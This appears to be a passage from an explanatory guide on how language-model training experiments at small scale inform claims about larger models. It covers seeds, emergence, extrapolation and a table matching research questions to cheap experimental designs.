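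Small training runs suit some questions. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, asks researchers to train models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a stricter category. Kallini and colleagues, and Misra and Mahowald, used its 100-million-word corpus. These limits are close to the amount of language that children hear, so researchers studying what can be learned from that much text don't need to extrapolate their results to a larger corpus. They can also search the whole corpus, change it and train with several random seeds. Models trained on a small corpus can still perform well. On the competition's own tests, the first year's winning design outperformed models trained on trillions of words.

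Applying the results of training experiments to deployed models requires extrapolation, and abilities can change with scale. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether Pythia models could continue a repeated sequence of numbers, using ten seeds at each of five model sizes. Some seeds never learned to do this at the smaller sizes, but all ten did at both 160 and 410 million weights. Larger models also learned earlier on average.

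The ability appeared suddenly in each run, and Baherwani and colleagues traced it to attention. When they took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the first checkpoint that could do the task and imposed them on the checkpoint before, most of the performance gap closed. The advantage of larger models may therefore be that they find such patterns sooner and more reliably. Each task in the main experiments was a single prompt, so the exact success counts might not hold for other prompts, although the researchers report that the general findings held with several.

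If size mainly makes success more likely, small models can be informative even when most of them fail. Zhao and colleagues trained transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. As the models grew, the most common score jumped suddenly, but the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually. Some runs succeeded at sizes where most still failed. A researcher with one run per size would probably have missed those successes and concluded that the models were too small.

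A small model's failure to learn a task is weak evidence about a large one, because the small model may be below the minimum size for the task, and training it again with more seeds can't fix that. Zhao and colleagues' one-layer models never learned to add longer numbers, however wide they were, and those runs alone gave no sign that deeper models would succeed.

A small model's success is better evidence, but it doesn't guarantee that a larger model will succeed. GPT-2 Small passed the *herself* test after Renduchintala and Bhatia added examples to its training data, while Llama-3 70B, trained on other data, scored at chance. On a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found that widening the network alone even lowered average accuracy over some ranges, because fewer runs succeeded.

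Specific abilities are harder to predict from small models than overall loss is. Biderman and colleagues cite 2025 research that found such predictions unreliable for many practical tasks. They also report that what a large model will memorise is easier to predict from an unfinished run of that model than from smaller, fully trained models.

Van der Wal and colleagues tried to predict which of their ten 410-million-weight runs would do badly. They grouped checkpoints into stages using statistics of the weights in smaller models, then counted how long each large run spent in each stage. With three of the four smaller sizes, the time spent in each stage accounted for at least 96% of the variation in final performance. But the prediction was reliable only after at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, when stopping a bad run would save little computation. The result also depends heavily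 on the same two bad runs.

A sensible way to extrapolate is to train several sizes of model on the same data with the same recipe, predict the share of successful runs at the next size, and then train that size to check. Comparing published models takes less compute, but their training data may differ in ways that confound the comparison. Even if a prediction holds at 400 million weights, a model with 70 billion is 175 times larger, so it is usually better to test a claim about one deployed model directly on that model.

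### Choosing a method

The table gives the cheapest design that can answer each of five common questions about a property or ability X.

| Question | Cheapest adequate design | Controls | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this model encode X? | Train a linear probe on the model's activations | Random labels, a model with random weights, and a classifier that sees only the text | The probe learns X itself |
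| Does this model use X? | Remove or alter X in the activations and measure the change in behaviour | Remove the same number of random directions | The change damages something else, or leaves part of X in place |
| Why did X arise? | Find when X appears in saved checkpoints, then retrain a small model with the suspected cause changed | Unchanged runs with the same seeds, and a change of similar size that should not affect X | The change has side effects, or the cause differs in larger models |
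| Can this architecture learn X? | Train a small model on data rich in X; one success is enough | Test items that rule out shortcuts; if runs fail, more seeds, sizes and recipes | Treating a few failures as proof that it can't |
| From what data can it learn X? | Train the same small model on versions of one corpus with examples of X added or removed | The same seeds for each version, and an equal amount of unrelated text added or removed | The filter misses examples, or the result holds only for that size and recipe |
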